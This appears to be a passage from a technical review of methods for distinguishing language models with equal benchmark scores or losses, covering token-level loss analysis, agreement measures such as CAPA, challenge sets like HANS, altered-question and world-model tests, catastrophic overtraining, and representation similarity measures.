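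The two collections of papers also show why a domain's loss is a poor measure of knowledge. They cover similar academic material, and much of the difference in their losses probably comes from how their compilers processed the text. Document length affects loss too. Short posts from the social network Gab had high perplexities, while long threads from the message board 4chan had lower ones, since a long thread gives a model more context to predict from.

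A preliminary analysis in *Paloma* found that loss on a given source could correlate with better scores on some benchmarks and worse on others. A difference between two models in one domain is therefore a reason to test the relevant skill, not proof that one model has more of it. Some differences will also arise by chance. If the models were equally good in all 546 domains, a 5% significance test would still flag about 27 domains.

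The loss can also be split by vocabulary entry instead of by source. For a 7-billion-parameter Pythia model tested on pages from 100 websites, about 5% of the vocabulary accounted for roughly half the total loss. The model predicted these frequent tokens better than rare ones on average, but they occurred so often that their losses still added up to more.

### Tokens that depend on distant text

Most tokens in a domain may have nothing to do with the skill in question. *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes LongPPL, which measures perplexity in long documents on only the tokens that depend strongly on distant text.

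To find these tokens, they use a separate model as an evaluator. It predicts each token twice, once from everything before it and once from only the last K tokens. They keep a token if it meets two conditions:

ln P(token | full context) − ln P(token | last K tokens) > 2

ln P(token | full context) > −2.

The first condition means that the distant text makes the token more than 7.4 times as probable. The second means that the evaluator gives the token a probability above 13.5% when it has the full context, which excludes tokens that remain hard to predict anyway. In the main experiments K was 4,096. Three invented tokens show how the rule works:

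| Probability from last 4,096 tokens | Probability from full context | Gain in log-probability | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 3.2 | Yes |
| 40% | 90% | 0.8 | No, because nearby text is almost enough |
| 0.1% | 5% | 3.9 | No, because it is still hard to predict |

Fang and colleagues checked the rule on LongEval, a benchmark in which a model has to find a number in one line of a long list. Most tokens in the standard response repeat the question, and only the number has to be looked up in the list. The two conditions together separated the number's tokens from the others with 98.2% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for the first condition alone.

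They then computed LongPPL for nine models on 50 government reports of up to 32,000 tokens. Fewer than 10% of the tokens in such reports gain more than 2 nats from distant text. The table gives the correlations with scores on three long-context benchmarks, where a value near −1 means that lower perplexity goes with higher scores:

| Benchmark | Ordinary perplexity | LongPPL |
|---|---|---|
| LongBench | −0.11 | −0.96 |
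| LongEval | 0.31 | −0.86 |
| RULER | 0.33 | −0.84 |

The evaluator was a Qwen2 model with 72 billion parameters, but a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion worked about as well. The contrast with ordinary perplexity is striking, but nine models are too few to measure a correlation precisely. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.84 runs from about −0.97 to −0.40. The models also came from several families with different tokenizers, and ordinary perplexity is measured per token, so the tokenizer problem described earlier may explain part of its poor result.

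*A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) cites several other experiments in which perplexity on long texts did not track how well models understood them. The survey reports a strong relation between perplexity and task performance on short texts. LongPPL also seems to lose its advantage on short texts. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared different ways of writing out the reasoning for short problems. With Gemma 3 4B, ordinary perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the results, compared with 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions of LongPPL.

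LongPPL's strict threshold also leaves out many smaller effects. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) measured how perplexity changed when models received twice as much context, at lengths from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens. In almost all settings, perplexity fell on more than 40% of the tokens. Distant text therefore seems to improve predictions slightly for many tokens and greatly for a few.

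To compare two tied models, researchers should select the tokens with a third model and score both models on that selection. Fang and colleagues found that LongPPL could not distinguish models' abilities when each model served as its own evaluator. This makes sense because the second condition would then keep only tokens that the model already predicted fairly well. But a shared evaluator excludes any token it can't predict, even if one of the two models can.

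### The deciding token in a sentence

Sometimes a single word decides whether a sentence is correct. Linguists build minimal pairs from such cases, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". A model passes the test if it gives the correct version a lower perplexity. But the difference in perplexity could come from the pronoun or from the tokens after it.

Suppose two models both prefer the correct sentence by 2.2 nats in total:

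| Token | Extra loss in the wrong sentence, model X | Extra loss in the wrong sentence, model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Full stop | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Total | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Share from the pronoun | 91% | 27% |

Model X assigns a low probability to "himself" after "Katherine". Model Y assigns "himself" and "herself" nearly the same probability, and its preference for the correct sentence comes mostly from assigning a low probability to the wrong sentence ending where it does. The two models have the same accuracy, and even the size of their preference is the same.

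In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a change in perplexity fell on the tokens that determined which label fit which sentence. They tested four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a pair of sentences and labelled, for example, one as ambiguous and the other as unambiguous. They then swapped the sentences, which made the labels wrong, and compared the perplexities of the two prompts token by token.

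As a check, they used strings of nonsense words in which the only meaningful difference was one real word. Most of the change fell on that word, as it should. In the ambiguity task, the deciding tokens had the strongest effect and sometimes accounted for all of the change. In two grammar tasks from BLiMP, one about pronouns and one about which nouns can be the doer of an action, they accounted for at most 50% of the change after an adjustment for a typical token's contribution. Accuracy was unrelated to the share of the change that fell on the deciding tokens, so a high score did not show that a model was responding to the expected word.

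Prins and colleagues conclude that the models also rely on cues other than the linguistically relevant ones. That is plausible, but swapping two sentences changes the context of every token that follows, so even a model that understood the contrast perfectly could predict those tokens differently. The method also requires knowing which token decides the answer. In a task about stereotypes, for instance, the meaning of the whole sentence may matter more than any one word.

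### A validation set for each capability

A developer who wants to compare models on mathematics or code can instead measure the loss on text that requires those skills. Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *SuperValid*, generated such text for six capabilities: general knowledge, basic mathematics, intermediate mathematics, writing code, completing code, and reasoning. One language model extracted the concepts behind questions from 16 benchmarks, a search tool found web text about those concepts, and another language model discarded irrelevant results. The first model then rewrote the remaining text into new passages, with questions, analyses and solutions. This produced 86,102 samples.

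For each capability, they fitted an S-shaped curve to models from many developers:

score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(a(L − b))).

Here L is the loss on the generated text, g is the score from guessing, and a and b set the steepness and position of the curve. The score is the average over the benchmarks for that capability.

For general knowledge, the mean squared error was 0.00067, which corresponds to a typical error of 2.6 percentage points. The typical error was 4.8 points using the retrieved web text without rewriting, and 8.5 points using the benchmark questions with the answers filled in, perhaps because the loss on those questions depends heavily on their format.

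Loss on the generated sets also tracked benchmark scores more reliably when the training data changed. Sun and colleagues trained a model on a trillion tokens, then on another trillion with more synthetic text. The switch abruptly changed the relation between ordinary validation loss and benchmark scores, but hardly affected the relation for the generated sets. Comparing two models trained on different mixtures could therefore be misleading with ordinary validation loss but still reliable with a capability set.

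These sets are less useful for comparing models that tie on the same benchmarks. Above the guessing level, the fitted curve matches each score to one loss, so models with equal scores should have similar losses, apart from the error of the fit. The sets can show that two models with the same overall average differ on code and mathematics. They are unlikely to reveal a skill that the original benchmarks missed, because the researchers built them from those benchmarks. Sun and colleagues also used each model's own tokenizer without converting the losses to bits per byte, so small differences between model families are hard to interpret.

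### Better predictions, fewer correct answers

Even when loss is measured on exactly the right tokens, a lower loss doesn't always mean more correct answers. In the yes-or-no example at the start, the more accurate model had the worse loss because it was overconfident. A more accurate model can also have the worse loss because it is too cautious.

Consider a model that is right 90% of the time but assigns only 60% confidence to its answers. Its loss is 0.551. A second model with 80% confidence reaches the same loss with an accuracy of only 76.3%. If the second model is right 80% of the time, its loss is 0.500, which is lower than the first model's even though its accuracy is ten percentage points lower. The first model has the higher loss because its confidence is far below its accuracy.

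Veličković and colleagues looked for such reversals in a small Transformer trained to tell whether a string of up to 16 bits contains an odd number of ones. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. On new strings of the lengths used in training, loss and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so checkpoints with lower loss were usually more accurate. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive. The checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the long strings had one of the worst losses and was among the most confident.

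Transformers are known to do poorly on this toy task at new lengths, so the reversal may be much rarer in ordinary language. Still, the reversal suggests that loss is least reliable as a guide to accuracy on inputs unlike the training text, where each confident mistake adds a lot to the loss.

Averaging the loss over a long answer can also hide errors. The theorem mentioned at the start, about strings that a model copies wrongly while barely raising its average loss, follows from a kind of continuity. For the Transformers it covers, two inputs of equal length that end in the same token and differ in a small enough fraction of their positions produce almost the same predictions. If one bit is flipped in a very long string that the model copies confidently and correctly, the fraction of changed positions is tiny, so the model still produces the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong.

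If the model gives the correct bit a probability of one in a million, the loss on that bit is 13.8 nats, which adds only 0.0014 nats to the average over 10,000 bits. The theorem guarantees that such strings exist but doesn't show that they are common. In principle, looking at the changed bit separately solves the problem, just as LongPPL separates a few important tokens from the rest.

### Multiple choice depends on relative loss

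When an evaluator scores a multiple-choice test by the probability of each option's text, only the differences between the options' losses affect the score. Suppose a model's losses on the right option and the best wrong one are 2.0 and 2.2 nats. After further training, they rise to 2.6 and 3.3. The model now predicts both texts worse, but the gap in favor of the right one has grown from 0.2 to 0.7 nats.

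Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, trained an ordinary next-token model with a billion parameters for 64 passes over 1.5 billion tokens. The validation loss eventually began to rise, the usual sign of overfitting. The losses on right and wrong answer options also rose, but the average gap between them kept growing, and benchmark performance continued to improve.

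They suggest that repeated training made the model overconfident about some pieces of text, which increased the loss from its mistakes without making it worse at telling options apart. They also compared models trained on low-, medium- and high-quality text. The medium-quality text gave the lowest validation loss, but the high-quality text gave better benchmark results.

This seems to conflict with what Qin and colleagues found, which was a single curve of benchmark performance against validation loss even when they repeated the training text. The results may differ because Ni and colleagues kept training long after the validation loss had started to rise. The improvement also has a limit, since performance eventually declined with only 0.5 billion distinct tokens and 192 passes. This effect is probably small for two models that have seen their training text only once or a few times. But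 if one of them has seen its text dozens of times, equal validation loss is weak evidence of equal ability.

### Why the parts usually agree

Models with the same average loss usually don't differ widely on ordinary text. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) compared models of different sizes from the same family at equal perplexity and found that they had improved on similar tokens. This fits the later finding that models of different sizes follow the same curve when benchmark score is plotted against loss.

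In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) analysed more than 1,400 checkpoints. They found that three simple statistics explained up to 98% of the variance in the probabilities the models gave to individual words: how frequent the word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how similar its meaning is to that of the context. If these statistics account for most of what two models predict, the models' predictions can't differ much on most words.

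Yet explained variance is an average too, and rare tokens barely affect it. Suppose the log-probabilities of words have a standard deviation of 3 nats (a variance of 9). Suppose also that a model learns a skill the three statistics don't capture, which moves its predictions 2 nats away from theirs on 0.1% of the words. This adds 0.001 × 2² = 0.004 to the unexplained variance, which is 0.04% of the total. The explained share would fall from 98% to 97.96%.

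The similarity that Xia and colleagues found has the same limit, because a few rare tokens would hardly change an overall comparison of where models improved. Both findings are therefore compatible with larger models learning rare tasks that smaller ones miss. One could look for such cases by subtracting the three statistics' predictions from each model's log-probabilities and comparing what remains on rare words and constructions. Comparing several seeds of each model would show how much of the difference is noise.

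## Behavioural tests that tell strategies apart

Splitting the loss into groups of tokens can show where two tied models predict differently, but it rarely shows how either model reaches its answers. To learn that from behaviour, researchers need inputs on which different strategies produce different outputs. Some tests need only the answers that both models have already given to a benchmark. Others need new questions, or the access to train the models further.

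### Agreement on single questions

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a benchmark's questions correctly, and count them as agreeing on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If they fail on the same questions, they agree on 100%. If they never fail on the same question, they agree on 60%. If their failures are independent, they agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%.

Error consistency, a measure first used for image classifiers, corrects for this chance level in the same way as Cohen's kappa:

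kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models agree on 90% of the questions, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.69. Only the first model is then right on 5% of all the questions, and only the second is right on another 5%. These are the questions to read first.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even when they are different answers. It also ignores how sure the models were. Their own measure, CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), uses the probability that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities:

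observed agreement = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) · p₂(o),

where the sum runs over the options o. For the chance level, let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and let every question have m options. Two independent models would spread the rest of their probability evenly over the wrong options, so

chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1).

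The formula for kappa stays the same. If the two earlier models with 80% accuracy answer four-option questions with complete confidence, chance agreement is 0.653. They are both right on 75% of the questions and both wrong on 15%. When both are wrong, CAPA is 0.71 if they always pick the same option and 0.28 if they always pick different ones. Error consistency is 0.69 in either case. Models that pick the same wrong option may well rely on the same misleading cue, which would be hard to detect from correctness alone.

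Uncertainty also lowers CAPA, so a low value doesn't always mean that two models use different strategies. A model that gives 70% to the right option and 30% to one wrong option on every question has a CAPA of only 0.125 with an exact copy of itself. It therefore helps to compute each model's CAPA with itself and with a model trained by the same recipe from a different seed. The comparison between seeds matters for any agreement measure, because the Pythia runs described earlier differed only in their seed and still gave different answers to many questions.

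Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of leading models become more similar as the models become more capable. This could mean that the models' strategies are converging, but shared training text or wrong answer keys could also lead different strategies to the same mistakes.

They also found that language models used as judges prefer models that resemble them. Nine judge models marked free-text answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, without seeing the correct answers. Their marks had an average correlation of 0.84 with the CAPA between the judge and the model it was marking, and correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%.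 Two models that tie when one model judges them may therefore get different scores from another judge.

Researchers can compare models' answers without access to the models' parameters. CAPA ideally uses the probability each model assigns to every option, but researchers who have only the answers can assign a probability of 1 to the chosen option.

### Challenge sets

High agreement on an ordinary test is weak evidence that two models use the same strategy. The standard example is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), which fine-tuned Google's masked language model BERT 100 times on the MNLI dataset. For each sentence pair in MNLI, the model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The runs all started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting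 weights of the small classifier on top.

The 100 runs looked almost identical on the ordinary test. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. At 84% accuracy, that means an error consistency of at least 0.74. All the runs were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and all were wrong on 526, some of which were arguably mislabelled.

McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a challenge set, meaning a set of items chosen so that different strategies give different answers. HANS targets shortcuts that a model could learn from MNLI. One of them, lexical overlap, is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of its words. This works for "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". It fails for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". These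 are the results on five kinds of items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer:

| What makes the shortcut fail | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Across all five kinds, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, where guessing would give 50%, so the runs differed greatly in how much they relied on the shortcut. But none handled the passive sentences, so even the runs that did best on swapped subjects and objects had not learned a general rule for who did what to whom.

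A run could also score well on these items just by rarely answering "implies". HANS includes other items on which the shortcut gives the right answer, and such a run would do badly on those. Every run scored between 93% and 98% on the lexical-overlap items of this kind, so a general tendency to avoid "implies" explains little of the spread.

The split also shows up in the models' parameters. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts that later researchers found the runs that did well on lexical overlap and the runs that failed in separate basins of the loss surface. That would be surprising if the differences on HANS were only noise in the answers.

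These were fine-tuned classifiers from 2019, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The design is still useful, and the minimal pairs scored by token loss in the previous section apply the same idea to single words. A challenge set requires only the models' outputs, but whoever builds it has to guess a specific shortcut, so it won't reveal a strategy that nobody thought of.

Prompt format is the main thing to rule out when testing models by prompting. In the nonsense-word check by Prins and colleagues, accuracy was high when the sentence made entirely of nonsense words came first in the prompt, and dropped when they reversed the order. In both orders, the change in perplexity fell mostly on the one real word. Someone who tried only the second order might have concluded that the models couldn't detect that word. For this reason, Prins and colleagues averaged accuracy over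 four prompt wordings and both orders.

### Altered questions

Detecting memorized benchmark answers requires a different test, because a model that has memorized them may not use a shortcut that fails on a particular kind of sentence. Researchers can change a question so that the memorized answer is wrong but the method for solving it stays the same.

Suppose model X has memorised the answers to half the questions in a mathematics benchmark and can solve 60% of the others. Model Y has memorised none and can solve 80%. Both score 80%, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. If someone changes the numbers in every question, X's score falls to 60% and Y's stays at 80%. If X's wrong answers often match the answers to the original questions, X is probably reproducing memorised answers.

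A drop in score is weaker evidence on its own, because the new questions may be harder. The new numbers should be about as large as the old ones, and the wording should be just as natural. Paraphrases that keep the original answer also help. If a model does worse on those too, unfamiliar wording may be the cause. A model that recalls the problem rather than its exact words can pass the paraphrases and still fail when the numbers change.

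A counterfactual version changes a rule instead of a number. In base 9, 27 + 35 is 63, so a model that answers 62 has given the base-10 answer. It may know how to carry digits but not understand what "base 9" means, so the test needs a control, such as asking which number follows 18 in base 9 (the answer is 20). If a model passes the control and still answers 62, it probably relies on familiar sums more than on a general procedure.

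Outsiders rarely know which questions were in a commercial model's training data. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training their own models on routes through Manhattan. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives a starting point and a destination, then a list of turns. They trained one model on the shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides, another on the shortest routes on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and a third on random walks.

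All three could give directions between pairs of points that were not in their training data. To alter the task, Vafa and colleagues introduced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's chosen turn with another legal one, and they always left a way to reach the destination. The table shows how often the complete route was valid:

| Training routes | Parameters | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
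|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 89 million | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest on altered maps | 1.5 billion | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 1.5 billion | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The first and third models tie without detours, but they are 92 points apart when there is a 10% chance of a detour. Size alone can't explain the gap, because the second model is as large as the third and did slightly worse than the first.

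Sequences in the first training set average about 41 tokens, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn gives roughly a third of the routes at least one. The share of valid routes fell by about as much, which suggests that the model rarely recovered from even one detour, whereas a driver with a map would plan a new route from the current corner.

The third model was trained on random walks, which contain many odd turns, so detours differed less from its training data than from the other models'. The experiment therefore shows that the first two models depended on routes resembling their training data, but not whether they lacked a map or had one and failed to use it after an unusual turn.

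### Tests for a consistent map

Legal next steps seem to be poor evidence that a model has learned a map. The same three models gave a legal next turn almost 100% of the time. Vafa and colleagues illustrate the problem with a variant of Connect 4 played on a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows. A program that gives every column the same probability ignores the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

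Testing continuations of several turns can distinguish situations that a single turn cannot. Suppose a taxi can drive two blocks east from one corner before the street ends, but only one block from another. "East" is legal at both corners, but "east, east" is legal only at the first. For any two situations, the shortest continuations that are legal in one and illegal in the other form a boundary between them. Vafa and colleagues compare the true boundary with the model's. They count a continuation as accepted if the model gives every turn in it a probability above 1%.

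Their first metric, sequence compression, compares pairs of different routes that lead to the same corner on the way to the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both routes, so the model should accept the same ones. The score is the share of pairs for which it does.

The second metric, sequence distinction, uses pairs of routes that end in different situations, and it has two parts. Recall is the share of continuations in the true boundary that the model accepts after the first route and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of continuations in the model's own boundary that are correct.

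| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest on altered maps | 100% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

Even the model trained on random walks treated two routes to the same situation differently half the time. The street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from its routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. To check whether occasional mistakes could cause this, they added errors to correct routes at the model's own error rate. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one.

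The low recall of the models trained on shortest routes is easier to explain by their training data. Shortest routes hardly ever include a legal turn away from the destination, so even a perfect predictor of those routes would give such a turn almost no probability. This doesn't explain the first model's low compression score, because the shortest way onward depends only on where the taxi is and where it is going. It may partly explain the second model's score, since the earlier turns carry some information about which altered map produced the route.

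Calibration can affect both metrics, because a model that spreads its probabilities more widely accepts more continuations at the same 1% threshold. Comparisons between models should therefore use several thresholds, as Vafa and colleagues did. The tests also require token probabilities and a domain whose legal moves are completely known, such as a game or a street network.

Language models of the time showed similar inconsistencies on small seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to fix the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it judged further clues consistently only 21% of the time, a measure called the compression score. Mixtral-8x22B and Qwen 1.5 72B both solved 88% of the puzzles but had compression scores of 35% and 21%. With standard errors of 5 and 4 points, that difference is only suggestive. The models also had to judge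 whether a clue was allowed, which is a less familiar question than who sits where.

### What a model infers from a few examples

A model may give consistent answers on the task it was trained for but not use the same knowledge on a new one. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang et al., 2025) tests for this by fine-tuning a model on a small new dataset and examining its predictions on other inputs. Many patterns fit a small dataset, so these predictions show which inputs the model treats as alike.

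One of their domains is a line with five positions. Each sequence of moves (left, right or stay) starts at position 1, so "right, right" and "right, stay, right" both end at position 3. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the model on some labelled sequences, and test it on others. They repeat this with many random labellings.

If the model relies on position, its predictions should match for sequences that end at the same position and often differ for sequences that end at different positions. The researchers measure these two properties separately because a model that always predicts 0 would do perfectly on the first and fail the second. On their scale, a perfect model scores 1 and an uninformative model scores 0.

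They pretrained five architectures on the moves alone, and each one's most probable next move was legal every time. After fine-tuning, they scored as follows:

| Architecture | Treats the same position alike | Tells different positions apart |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

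The standard errors are 0.02 to 0.03, so the LSTM, an older recurrent design, is clearly ahead of the Transformer on both. All of these models except the Transformer update an internal state after every token, which suits a task about tracking a position. Their advantage may not carry over to ordinary text.

On the board game Othello, pretraining the Transformer on 20 million games didn't improve the first score, which was 0.70 with pretraining and 0.71 when the researchers trained the same network on the new task from random weights. The second score fell from 0.84 to 0.62.

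Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason. The models tend to group situations by which next moves are legal. On the line, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same three moves. In Othello, two different boards can have the same legal moves, and all five architectures were less likely to tell such boards apart than boards whose legal moves differed. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that still had the right legal moves, which is enough for predicting the next move but not for counting pieces.

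Their most ambitious example is a 109-million-parameter Transformer that predicts the orbits of planets almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, then searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. They found a different formula in each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. Three of the five didn't involve the distance between the planet and its sun. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

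A model may do poorly on this test because it has not learned the relevant structure or because the fine-tuning did not bring it out. Comparing it with an untrained network and with a model that is given the true state helps by showing that the data were sufficient. When comparing two tied models, researchers should also repeat the test with several learning rates and dataset sizes, since one model may need different settings from the other. They need permission to fine-tune both models, or at least to put the labelled examples in the prompt.

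### How much a model forgets

Fine-tuning can also damage what a model has already learned, and models with similar scores can differ in how much they lose. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints from the training run of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each.

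Before fine-tuning, checkpoints with more training were always better. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse than the one trained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions. It was also over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks, which put it about level with a checkpoint trained on half as much text. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not find it in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Those models were trained on only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 3,000 for the smaller model, so they may not have reached the point where it begins.

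The OLMo-1B checkpoints all came from one run, so the later ones also had a lower learning rate. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters. The noise raised perplexity more in models trained on more text, and eventually this increase outweighed the benefit of the extra training. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had the same effect.

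Choosing the best learning rate for each model helped only on some tasks. When a 30-million-parameter model was fine-tuned on each of six datasets, long pretraining still led to worse perplexity on the original text in four cases and on the new task in two.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that catastrophic overtraining is due more to learning-rate decay than to the amount of text alone. They studied two public models, SmolLM3 3B and Apertus 8B, whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of training and lowered it at the end. The models' sensitivity to noise stayed flat during the constant phase and rose sharply once the decay began. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning rose at the same point.

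Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational and doesn't strictly establish causation. Their explanation could still apply to the controlled runs, because Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate gradually to zero over each run. Longer runs therefore spent more steps at low learning rates.

*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about tied models. It compares the usual optimizer, AdamW, with a method that favours flat minima. At each step, the method moves the parameters a short way in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original parameters. Small changes to the parameters raise the loss less at a flat minimum, so a model trained this way should forget less when fine-tuned.

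The researchers matched 60-million-parameter models on pretraining loss and fine-tuned them on five datasets, including code, mathematics and music. From each model's runs that reached a set loss on the new data, they selected the one that forgot least. The models trained for flatness consistently forgot less. In a larger test, they continued training a billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 50 billion tokens with each method. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the flatter version's performance on the original benchmarks dropped 31% less. Three of the researchers also worked on the overtraining paper, so an independent group has yet to confirm the result.

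Other training settings also seem to matter. Watts and colleagues found that a higher peak learning rate or a shorter learning-rate decay reduced forgetting, even when it made pretraining loss worse. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that stronger weight decay, which shrinks the parameters a little at every step, produced models that learned new tasks better.

These results seem to conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, who found that training beyond convergence made masked models flatter and their representations more useful. Springer and colleagues reply that ordinary pretraining on web text rarely converges, so the two papers cover different situations.

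A fair test of forgetting needs the parameters of both models, a range of fine-tuning learning rates, and a comparison at equal loss on the new task. Rofin and colleagues found that higher learning rates left four different billion-parameter models with worse general abilities, even at the same fine-tuning loss.

A model that forgets more than another may still use the same strategy. For example, suppose a program multiplies its input by one parameter and then by another. If both parameters are 1, adding 0.1 to each raises the output by 21%. If they are 10 and 0.1, the program gives the same output by the same steps, but adding 0.1 to each raises it by 102%. Tests of forgetting can therefore distinguish models that a developer would want to treat differently, but only tests of what the models compute on new inputs, or of their internals, can show that they solve problems differently.

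## Comparing internal representations

Anyone with the parameters of two models can run them on the same inputs and compare their activations. This works even for models of different size and architecture, but the resulting similarity scores are hard to interpret. Two models can compute the same outputs from very different activations, and models with almost the same predictions can have unrelated representations.

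### Three measures

Suppose two models read the same 1,000 sentences, and a researcher records each model's activation vector at the end of every sentence. The vectors usually have different lengths in the two models. Even when the lengths match, the tenth number in one model need not correspond to the tenth in the other. Most measures therefore compare relations between inputs, such as whether two sentences with similar vectors in one model also have similar vectors in the other.

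Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses inner products. Subtract each model's average vector from its activations, and let K_A(i, j) be the inner product of model A's vectors for inputs i and j. With K_B defined the same way, linear CKA is

CKA = Σ K_A(i, j) · K_B(i, j) / √(Σ K_A(i, j)² · Σ K_B(i, j)²),

where the sums run over all pairs of inputs. It is 1 if the two tables of inner products are proportional. Rotating one model's vectors, or multiplying them all by the same number, doesn't change it. Large inner products dominate the sums, so CKA mostly ignores directions in which the activations vary little, even if the model relies on them.

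Nearest-neighbour overlap is computed by finding the k closest other inputs to each input in each model, taking the share that the two lists have in common, and averaging over inputs. It uses only the ranking of distances, so it ignores how far away the neighbours are. It also ignores how the more distant inputs are arranged.

A linear probe, the kind of classifier that Liu and colleagues used, computes weighted sums of the model's activations to test for one chosen property, such as whether a sentence's subject is plural. It doesn't detect any other property, and it can succeed even if the model never uses the chosen one.

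### Different activations, same outputs

Take a layer with two activations whose next step is to add them up. Now multiply the first activation by 4 and the second by 1/4, and change the weights of the next step from 1 and 1 to 1/4 and 4:

| Input | Original activations | Output | New activations | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| b | (1, 0) | 1 | (4, 0) | 1 |
| c | (0, 2) | 2 | (0, 0.5) | 2 |

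The outputs are identical, but the CKA between the two versions is only 0.47. The nearest neighbour of input a changes from b to c, so the overlap for k = 1 is two thirds. A probe can do equally well on both versions because its weights can also undo the change.

The same trick works for any invertible matrix A. If the next linear map is W, then

W h = (W A⁻¹)(A h),

so replacing the activations h by A h and the map W by W A⁻¹ leaves everything after that point unchanged. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, made random changes of this kind to language models. Measures based on activations showed less and less similarity, although the models' outputs stayed the same. A low score is therefore not enough to show that two models use different strategies.

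Researchers disagree about whether a similarity measure should ignore all invertible maps. Those who proposed CKA argued that it should ignore only rotations and similar changes, because the relative sizes of activations matter for the task and affect how gradient descent proceeds (recounted in Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025, *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*).

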